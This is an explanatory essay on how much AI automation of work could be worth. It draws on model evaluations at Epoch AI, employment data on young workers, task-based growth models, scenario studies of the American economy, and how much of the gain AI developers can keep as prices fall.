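In an October study, the research nonprofit Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against lists of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

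This does not mean that they could do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if an employee had handed it in. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a model that understands a task tends to get many things right together. But results on AA-Briefcase, a test built from thousands of scattered emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts, show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on just 3% of tasks.

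The mistakes at Epoch were often errors of judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little space for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An employee who did this would need a supervisor who understood the experiment, and the supervisor might prefer to run it themselves.

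In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee.

Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the October study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the staff keep removing tasks that AI learns to do, the models will always look as if they can't do the job, even after they have taken over much of it. The study is therefore poor evidence about the share of Epoch's total work that AI could do, though it is still good evidence about the tasks that remain. Epoch's researchers and designers also have high standards, and a typical office may ask for less.

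An earlier study by MIT researchers covered many more professions. Fortune (2026) reported in April that they had tested 41 language models, and compared the models' usual performance to that of a "disenchanted intern" who meets the minimum standard but needs someone to improve the result. Those models are now old, and minimally acceptable work has buyers. A firm might use it for internal notes and pay a person to write to customers.

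### How many people use AI at work

If AI could already do a large part of the work firms pay people to do, at a worthwhile price, firms should be using it. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

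The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. If the Census gives every business equal weight, a hair salon with four employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000, and most businesses are small. Employees may also use a chatbot when their employer hasn't adopted AI. Of the three numbers, daily use is probably the best guide to how many people have made AI a regular part of their job, though it includes people who only ask for help with one email.

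Adoption figures are weak evidence for or against replacement. A translator can use AI all day and still have a job, and if a firm has already replaced its translators, Gallup's survey can't include them as workers there. Researchers need data on jobs to detect replacement. According to the think tank Brookings, several have matched exposure ratings with employment records to see whether more exposed occupations do worse.

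*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026, and finds no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

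"19% below" is easy to misread as a 19% fall. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, so the ratio of the two changes is

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, such as those that involve physical work.

In the accompanying summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an aid. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely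 on know-how from practice. This is roughly what we would expect if language models, which learn mainly from text, had started to compete with beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and when they allow for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the difference in trends also appeared before many people used generative AI. SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so something else must have started any fall that began before then.

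Evidence from other countries is mixed too. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, though total employment had not noticeably declined. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak labour market for beginners generally. The American and French results are consistent with AI having begun to replace some junior work, but the Canadian result is a good reason not to be confident of this yet.

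Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the pay involved would be small. Suppose five million people aged 22 to 25 would otherwise be working in the more exposed occupations, for $45,000 a year each. A 19% shortfall is 950,000 jobs and about $43 billion a year, or 0.3% of the American wage bill.

### From a passed test to a replaced job

The table puts all three methods on the same scale, very roughly. The figure for the tests is Fable 5's success rate on freelance projects multiplied by the pay for all American jobs that people could do from home, which is 46% of $17 trillion by Dingel and Neiman's estimate. This is generous in some ways, because an office job includes much more than separate projects.

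| Basis for the estimate | Calculation | American pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's rating of working hours, including robots | 57% of $17 trillion | $9.7 trillion |
| McKinsey's rating, software only | 44% of $17 trillion | $7.5 trillion |
| Fable 5's success rate on freelance projects | 15.8% of $7.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Missing jobs of young workers, if AI caused the whole gap | 19% of $225 billion | $0.04 trillion |

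The largest figure is more than 200 times the smallest, partly because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. Employment data from mid-2026 therefore mostly reflect decisions managers made about older models. But the ratings and the tests both concern what AI can do now, and they still differ by a factor of six or more.

One reason is that a GDPval request contains everything the model needs to know, whereas a real employee first has to find out what the manager wants, which version of the spreadsheet is current and why last year's plan failed. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less of this information. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can automate whole professions.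 They still expect higher scores to go along with greater usefulness in real work. Firms can reduce the problem by giving AI access to their files and messages, though results from AA-Briefcase suggest that access alone is not enough.

The cost of checking AI's work also reduces the addressable share. A client who orders a structural drawing may need an engineer to check it, and that engineer's time costs almost as much as the drawing. The share is therefore larger in trades where checking is cheap, such as programming, even if AI makes as many mistakes there.

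Someone also has to answer for mistakes that nobody catches. In 2023 an American judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The following year a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. These sums are small, but a wrong diagnosis or a collapsed balcony could cost millions. As long as the buyer carries this risk, it makes sense to keep a qualified person in the job, even if that person rarely changes the AI's work. A developer could offer to pay for its system's mistakes instead, but would then have to charge more.

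Finally, most jobs include some work away from a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that equals most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and points out that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

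How much an employer can save in wages on such a job depends on how it can rearrange the remaining tasks. Suppose AI takes over everything the hypothetical claims clerk does except inspecting cars, which is 20% of the work. Two insurers with 50 clerks each would get the same score in the ratings, but they might not save the same amount. An insurer with all its clerks in one city could keep ten of them as full-time inspectors and save 40 salaries. An insurer with a single clerk in each of 50 distant towns would still need someone in every town, so it might find part-time inspectors or go on paying 50 salaries for much less work.

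## What economic models say replacing labour would be worth

After AI takes over an insurance clerk's paperwork, somebody still has to inspect the damaged cars. Leftover work like this limits how much automation can benefit an employer or a whole economy. It is one reason replacing a worker can be worth much less or much more than the worker's wage.

### An economy with two tasks

Economists usually study automation with a task model. The economy combines many tasks to produce its output, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever are cheaper. Two tasks are enough to show how this works. Imagine an island with 100 workers, half of whom do paperwork while the other half do repairs. If P is the amount of paperwork they do in a year and R is the amount of repairs, the island produces

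Y = 4 × P × R / (P + R)

crates of goods. Each worker does one unit of work, so output is 4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 100 crates. The workers share it equally, so the clerks earn 50 crates in total.

Machines then take over the paperwork. The example assumes for now that they cost nothing to run and that none of the clerks can learn to do repairs. The table shows what happens as the machines do more paperwork, if competition sets the price of each task at what one more unit of it adds to output.

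| Units of paperwork | Output (crates) | Paid for paperwork | Paid for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 133 | 44 | 89 |
| 500 | 182 | 17 | 165 |
| 5,000 | 198 | 2 | 196 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A hundred times as much paperwork doesn't quite double output. Further improvements in the machines could not raise output above 200 crates, because only 50 people can do repairs, which have become a bottleneck task.

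Developers competing to sell paperwork would earn 17 crates between them, and eventually 2, instead of the clerks' 50, because an extra page is worth almost nothing once paperwork is abundant. The island as a whole still gains up to 100 crates, twice what the clerks used to earn. The repairers' pay quadruples, while the clerks have no income.

The gain is larger if the clerks can retrain as repairers. With unlimited paperwork and 100 repairers, output is 400 crates, and the gain of 300 crates is six times the clerks' old pay.

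Real machines cost money to run. Suppose each unit of machine paperwork uses c crates' worth of chips and electricity, firms can buy any amount at that price, and every clerk retrains. The islanders then have 100 × (2 − √c)² crates left after paying for the machines. If a machine costs 90% of what a clerk did, they gain 11 crates. If it costs 10%, they gain 184. The gain exceeds the clerks' old pay of 50 crates only if the machine costs less than about 60% of what a clerk did.

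These results depend heavily on how well the economy can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. With two tasks, the general formula is

Y = (w₁^(1/σ) × y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂^(1/σ) × y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of each task and w₁ and w₂ are their weights, which add up to 1. The island has equal weights and a σ of 0.5. If σ were 0.6, unlimited paperwork would nearly triple output without any retraining, and if σ were 1 or more, output could grow forever. The RAND simulation had no bottlenecks of this kind, because Sytsma treated AI agents as perfect substitutes for workers.

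### Weak links since 1950

Jones and Tonetti applied a task model to American economic history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call tasks "weak links" because when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, even an infinite amount of most tasks produces only a finite total output.

They estimated how much automation had contributed to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. To do this, they calculated what would have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at their historical rate. Essentially all the TFP growth in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, because the machines would have improved only at tasks that no longer limited output.

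Jones and Tonetti also found that replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of machines has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of labour and everything else combined. At that rate, a machine that costs as much as a clerk today will cost half as much as the clerk in about 14 years.

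The wages AI replaces can overstate its value to the economy. When a firm first replaces a clerk with a machine that costs as much as the clerk's salary, the economy is no richer. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technology that displaces workers without raising productivity much.

Jones and Tonetti then extended the model into the future, with machines also automating research. The growth rate rises slowly for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more. By 2040 output is only 4% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and by 2060 it is 19% higher.

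Long-run growth and the division of income depend on whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. If they do, growth explodes and owners of capital end up with all the income. If people keep even a small set of tasks forever, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, and labour's share of income rises to 100% because human work is the only thing still scarce. Yet output looks very similar in both cases over the first 75 years.

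The historical result is more convincing than the forecast, because the forecast is based on the pace of past automation, which AI may well exceed. Jones and Tonetti describe all their numbers as very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate the fraction of tasks automated in each sector.

### When machines can do every task

Restrepo asks what happens if machines can do everything and computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which does not have to.

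He finds that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If repairs were a bottleneck and were done only by people, their price would keep rising as everything else became abundant, until it was worth using computers for them too. Supplementary work doesn't become as expensive, so people may keep some of it.

After that, nothing limits output except computing power. In the simple case where all work is bottleneck work,

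Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Labour and compute now add to each other, so output can grow as fast as compute does, even if the number of workers stays the same.

A worker's pay in this economy depends on how much compute the worker saves. Suppose a machine would need 20 units of compute to do an hour of an engineer's work, and each unit could produce $2 worth of goods elsewhere. Hiring the engineer frees those 20 units, so the engineer can earn $40 an hour. An employer would not pay more, because a machine would be cheaper. People who do supplementary work earn less than the equivalent compute would cost, because otherwise employers would have automated their work too.

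Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows, though this could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, the world's 3.6 billion workers have 36,000 to 3.6 million times the computing capacity of all its computers. If computer capacity doubled every year, it would take 15 to 22 years to catch up. Better algorithms could shorten this greatly, since a machine may not need as much computation as a brain to do the same job.

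Workers as a group don't necessarily become poorer when their share of income falls. Restrepo shows that their total pay, measured in goods, is at least as high as it was before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, and in a competitive economy they would do so if they could earn more there. The argument fails if they also need land or energy, because the rest of the economy may outbid them for those resources. Individual workers can also still lose pay. For example, if a breakthrough suddenly lets machines do the last task that only translators could do, translators' pay drops at once.

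Restrepo's result implies that replacing labour could be worth many times today's wage bill without reducing workers' total pay. Suppose the world economy grew to ten times its 2025 size, from $118 trillion to $1,180 trillion a year, while workers went on earning $62 trillion. Their share would be about 5%, and most of the other $1,100 trillion or so would go to the owners of compute.

But this income would go to whoever owns the computers, which might not be the company that invented AGI. It would also come only at the end of a process that depends on computing power growing without limit, and Restrepo gives no dates for that process. A company deciding what to spend this year needs to know how soon the growth would arrive.

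### How much it would pay to invest now

Epoch AI built a model to answer this kind of question. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, but in this model it depends on how much people invest. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes three modules:

- The AI development module converts spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.
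- The automation module converts effective compute into work. Training a larger model raises the fraction of tasks that AI can do, and running it on more chips provides more "digital workers" for each of those tasks.
- The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, human workers, other capital and natural resources to calculate output.

People consume part of the output and invest the rest, some of it in AI. The AI investment pays for more compute, which automates more tasks and raises output again. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each point to make a typical household as well off as possible over time.

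Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion in the model, or 24% of world output. They compare this with OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments. Epoch AI's 2025 announcement of the model, *GATE*, estimates that spending on compute alone might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time.

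Potlogea and Ho explain this largely by the size of the wage bill, which they put at about $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth that much, having it a year earlier would be worth about $50 trillion, so spending $25 trillion to get it a year sooner would be a good investment. This reasoning relies on the same assumption, that the wages replaced measure the value created. In the island example, wages would understate the value of a nearly free machine and greatly overstate the value of one that cost almost as much as a clerk.

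The result also depends on how certain the planner is about what AI can do. In the basic version, the planner is certain that enough compute will automate every task, including physical ones, and the model leaves out the need to design and build robots first. When Epoch's researchers gave the planner a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and also assumed that investors would undervalue research that benefits others, investment fell from 24% to about 15% of world output. Undervaluing research barely changed initial investment by itself, so the uncertainty mattered much more.

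Growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, even though the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6. If digital workers did an unlimited amount of 30% of tasks and all the displaced people moved to the other 70%, the total amount of useful work could rise about 2.5-fold, enough for roughly five years of growth at 20%. AI would then have to automate more tasks for growth to continue at that rate.

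Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by adding uncertainty, workers who could never change tasks, and undervalued research. The simulated economy still grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, praised it for taking physical limits and bottlenecks seriously, which many technology leaders do not.

Even so, the model's creators doubt some of its predictions. Potlogea and Ho call the basic version's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI describes some of the predictions as unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho still treat the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap could equally be evidence that the model leaves out something investors know about, such as the difficulty of building robots or the risk of heavy taxes. Like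 Sytsma's planner, the model's planner counts society's gain rather than an investor's profit, and it ignores the possible harms of AI.

### Three paths to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's research institute, compares optimistic and pessimistic assumptions within one task model of the American economy. Jones also worked with Tonetti on weak links. The model again uses a σ of 0.5.

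Each scenario specifies how much of the economy's work AI can affect by 2030, how often people use it for that work, how much it saves, and whether it replaces workers or assists them. Only "cognitive" jobs are directly exposed. These are management, professional, sales and office jobs, and they make up about 62% of American employment. Displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere, and some stay unemployed while they search. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

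| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Productivity (TFP) compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
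| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, and almost 18% of them are unemployed. Builders, carers and others in jobs that AI doesn't affect earn about 34% more, for the same reason as the island's repairers.

The GDP gain from automation is about two thirds of the wages it replaces in the modest scenario and nearly twice those wages in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues weight each task by its share of the wage bill, and labour starts with 60% of income. In the extreme scenario, AI therefore does work that would have cost 30% × 60% = 18% of GDP in wages, and GDP rises by 32%. In the modest scenario, the wages are 2.4% of GDP and the gain is 1.6%.

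However, part of the rise in GDP comes from extra machines and data centres that somebody has to pay for. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56% more capital than it would have without AI. TFP leaves out this contribution, and its rise is smaller than the wages in all three scenarios. By this stricter measure, the wages would overstate the gain, though not by much in the extreme scenario.

How quickly the economy can add capital also has a large effect on workers. In the extreme scenario, if capital responds only weakly to higher returns, GDP rises by 21% and the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI. If investors will supply any amount of capital at the usual return, GDP rises by 43% and the average wage ends up 30% higher. When data centres are scarce, their owners can charge high rents, which come partly out of wages.

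The model leaves out advances in robotics and allows AI to speed up scientific discovery only slightly. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes that the model also excludes recessions, political opposition and catastrophic risks from AI. Axios adds that workers' share of income had already fallen to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. Measures of this share vary, but the conventional 60% that Korinek and colleagues start from may be too high.

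### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. They then ran the model using responses from the 3,259 people who answered every question.

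The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%. These figures show what the economy would look like if both the public's expectations about AI and the economic model were correct. Nobody was asked to forecast GDP or unemployment directly.

Adults' expectations also vary widely around the median. 39% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40% think it never will. About 30% expect AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, and 49% expect it to at least halve the time.

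### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; working paper 2024), which predicted that AI would raise American productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, contrasts this with much larger estimates from Goldman Sachs, which expected AI to add $7 trillion, or 7%, to world GDP over ten years, and McKinsey, which expected it to add between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year.

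Acemoglu's method uses a rule called Hulten's theorem. If a firm finds a cheaper way to do a task, the economy's productivity rises by roughly the task's share of all spending multiplied by the proportion saved. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's work, that using it would pay for 23% of that, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%:

20% × 23% × 14% ≈ 0.7%

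The 23% came from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, so it is probably too low for language models. But even if AI were cost-effective for all the exposed tasks, the estimate would rise only to about 3%. A much larger gain requires AI to do far more of the economy's work or to make that work far cheaper.

Korinek and colleagues use the same rule as a first approximation. With their numbers for the modest scenario, it gives

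60% × 20% × 20% × 0.30 ≈ 0.7%

where 60% is labour's share of income and 0.30 is the saving on each task, measured in logarithms. This is almost exactly Acemoglu's figure, although they expect it by 2030 and he allowed ten years. With the numbers for the extreme scenario, the same calculation gives about 14%.

The gap between the low and high estimates therefore has little to do with economic theory. Jones co-wrote both a forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and a scenario in which it is 32% higher by 2030. The forecast assumes that automation continues roughly as it has in the past, while the scenario assumes that AI is doing 30% of all work within four years. Economists who accept similar assumptions about the past can also disagree. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at productivity gains of 0.7 percentage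 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

In May 2026 Digital Today reported that Acemoglu's view had changed little in two years, and that he thought the data had yet to confirm claims that AI was replacing large numbers of jobs. A month later he told Fortune (2026) that to get really huge productivity gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI". He doubted that AGI was near, because current models can't read a room or connect ideas across fields, and often fail where human judgment matters most.

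Acemoglu's estimate is a forecast of what limited AI would be worth, and he accepts that AGI could be worth far more, so it is a much weaker objection to building AGI than people sometimes suppose. Developers have since released better models, including the ones that failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee in November. A low estimate remains plausible for the next few years if those weaknesses persist, but the 20% and 14% in his calculation will both be too small if developers overcome them.

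### Who would buy the output

A common objection to large estimates is that workers are also customers. If machines replaced them, workers would have no money to spend, and companies would have nobody to sell to.

The objection confuses the total amount of income with who receives it. When a firm replaced a $50,000 clerk with a $5,000 machine, the full $50,000 went to the firm and its customers, the developer, and the suppliers of chips and electricity. The same is true of a whole economy, because everything buyers pay, apart from tax, becomes somebody's wages, profit, rent or interest.

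In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total labour income is almost exactly the same as it would be without AI, but income from capital is 81% higher. For every $100 of income without AI, workers would receive $60 and owners of capital $40. With AI, workers would still receive about $60, but owners would receive about $72. Companies would sell less to laid-off office workers. Owners of capital would have all of the extra income, so companies would sell more to shareholders, or to other companies building data centres.

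The objection is stronger in the short run. Shareholders tend to save more of their income than clerks do, and if nobody borrows or invests those savings, companies lose sales and may dismiss more people. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, such lost sales leave every firm worse off. Korinek and colleagues left this feedback out of their model, so we can't use it to estimate how serious the problem would be. Central banks and governments can counteract a fall in spending, for example by cutting interest rates or sending people money, but they don't always act quickly enough.

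Distribution is the more lasting problem. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. Such rapid growth could produce a lot of extra tax revenue to pay for the transfer, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

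Governments might not make such transfers. Korinek and colleagues say that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent, and that compensation mostly doesn't happen by itself. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider both supporting laid-off workers and changing how capital is taxed and owned. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns.

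Compensation is harder to afford when automation is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. Korinek and colleagues tested a case in which AI is no more capable than in the substantial scenario, but mostly replaces workers and creates no new tasks for them. Capital is also slow to expand. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would take 84% of the economy's gain.

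## How much of the gain the builders could keep

A technology can make society much richer and earn its inventor very little. The capture rate is the fraction of the total gain that developers keep as profit. The developer who rented out a machine clerk for $5,000 a year kept $2,000 of a total gain of $37,000, a capture rate of about 5%, assuming the human clerk found another job.

The clerk's wage limits what a buyer will pay, and most buyers will pay much less. If a firm has to spend $8,000 a year on staff time to check the machine's work, it will pay at most $42,000 to replace a $50,000 clerk. Suppose a second developer then offers an identical machine, which also costs $3,000 a year to run. If the first charges $42,000, the second can take every customer by charging $41,000. The first can then drop its price to $40,000, and both have a reason to keep cutting until the price reaches $3,000.

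Economists call this Bertrand competition. The two developers would together receive $3 million a year for doing the work of 1,000 clerks, which is 6% of the $50 million the clerks used to earn, and would have nothing left to pay for research. If the same 6% applied to the whole wage bill of $62 trillion, the market's revenue would be less than $4 trillion a year.

Korinek and Vipra judged in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the market for leading AI models was close to this in November 2024. In little more than a year, 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons, users preferred the top-ranked model's answers to the fourth-ranked model's only 57.7% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

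### What past innovators kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the gain from their innovations American innovators had kept. Schumpeterian profits are what a company earns from an innovation on top of the normal return on its capital. Profits would rise along with productivity if innovators kept the gain from a cheaper way of making something, but would hardly change if competition passed the gain on to buyers through lower prices.

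Prices absorbed nearly all of it. Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gain, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the study. They kept about 7% at first, and competition then eroded their profits by about 20% a year. If the gain to society lasts forever, these two numbers combine roughly as

capture rate = 7% × r / (r + 20%)

where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 9%, this gives 2.2%.

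Nordhaus used the dot-com boom to show how wrong investors could be about the share of the gain that companies would keep. In his example, internet and computer companies made up 5% of the economy, and after 1995 their productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year at no cost. If they had kept 90% of the gain, their shares would have gained about $6 trillion in value, which is close to what happened on the stock market between 1995 and 2000. At a capture rate of 2.2%, the proportional increase would have been only about $150 billion, so investors could have paid far too much even if they were right about how useful the internet would be.

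AI developers might keep more than 2.2% of the gain. That figure is an average over every kind of innovation, including those that competitors can easily copy, such as better ways to stack a warehouse. Amazon and Google, which were both operating during the dot-com boom, later made very large profits. Nordhaus also excluded the normal return on capital, which a developer that owned its data centres would earn as well.

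Profits that shrink by 20% a year are still about half their original level after three years, but competitors have recently matched AI developers' best models in much less time.

### Falling prices

Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones.

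This understates the fall, because a token from a 2026 model is worth more than one from a 2020 model. The price of a fixed level of performance has dropped much faster. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen by a factor of 40 a year. On other tests the factor ranged from 9 to 900, though the fastest falls were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which used a larger set of prices, estimated that prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year.

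If the price of a machine clerk fell tenfold in a year, from $5,000 to $500, and running costs also fell tenfold, from $3,000 to $300, the developer would still keep 40% of its revenue, but its profit per clerk would fall from $2,000 to $200. To earn as much as before, it would need ten times as many customers or more demanding work for the machine to do.

Developers have mostly relied on more demanding work. Epoch AI points out that hard tasks are expensive when a model first manages them, though the cost of any given ability then falls quickly. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, says many people still pay for the most intelligent model because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A developer can therefore charge well for what only its newest model can do, but must keep paying for research to have something new to sell. If AI ever became good enough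 for nearly all paid work, customers would have less reason to pay extra for the next model.

### What users would pay to keep their chatbots

Consumer surplus, the buyers' part of the gain, doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it for American adults by asking whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for money. The researchers offered each person one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500, and used the answers to estimate how many users would accept any given offer.

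In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 a month. The total for a year was therefore

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the value of generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025 by the same method. The latest increase came from new users, since the value per user fell slightly after March.

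Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this with the $14.2 billion they estimate consumers worldwide paid the main developers in 2025, based on a forecast by the research firm Gartner. Even if Americans had paid all of it, the developers would have received only 11% of revenue and consumer surplus combined, using the July 2025 estimate. In an earlier comparison, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put surplus in 2024 at $97 billion and American revenue at about $7 billion, a share of 7%. Both shares overstate how much of the gain the developers kept, because they count revenue rather than profit.

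The surplus estimates depend heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. The median user wanted only about $11 a month. A blogger writing as stevenc81 calculates that using the median would reduce the total to $16 billion, but a total has to be calculated from the average. If ten people get nothing from a tool and an eleventh gets $1,100 of value, the group gains $1,100, although the median is zero.

Stevenc81 has better reason to doubt that the enthusiasts' answers are reliable. Nobody had to give anything up, and 12% of users refused even $500. Stevenc81 also objects that about half the respondents use AI for work, so some of that value should be credited to their employers. After several such corrections, stevenc81 estimates about $25 billion a year, with a plausible range of $5 billion to $60 billion. At $25 billion, developers would have received more than a third of the combined total, so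 this evidence for a low capture rate is weaker than it appears from the headline figure.

Neither estimate measures what employers gain when they replace staff, but the survey helps explain why chatbots are cheap. The average respondent used 2.6 different products, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. So even people who might pay a lot to keep AI in general have little reason to pay much for any one company's version.

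### Free models a few months behind

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its creator can't charge users for access the way OpenAI charges for its models. Users still have to pay for their own computers or pay a hosting company to run the model. Competition among hosting companies pushes the price of using an open-weight model towards the cost of running it.

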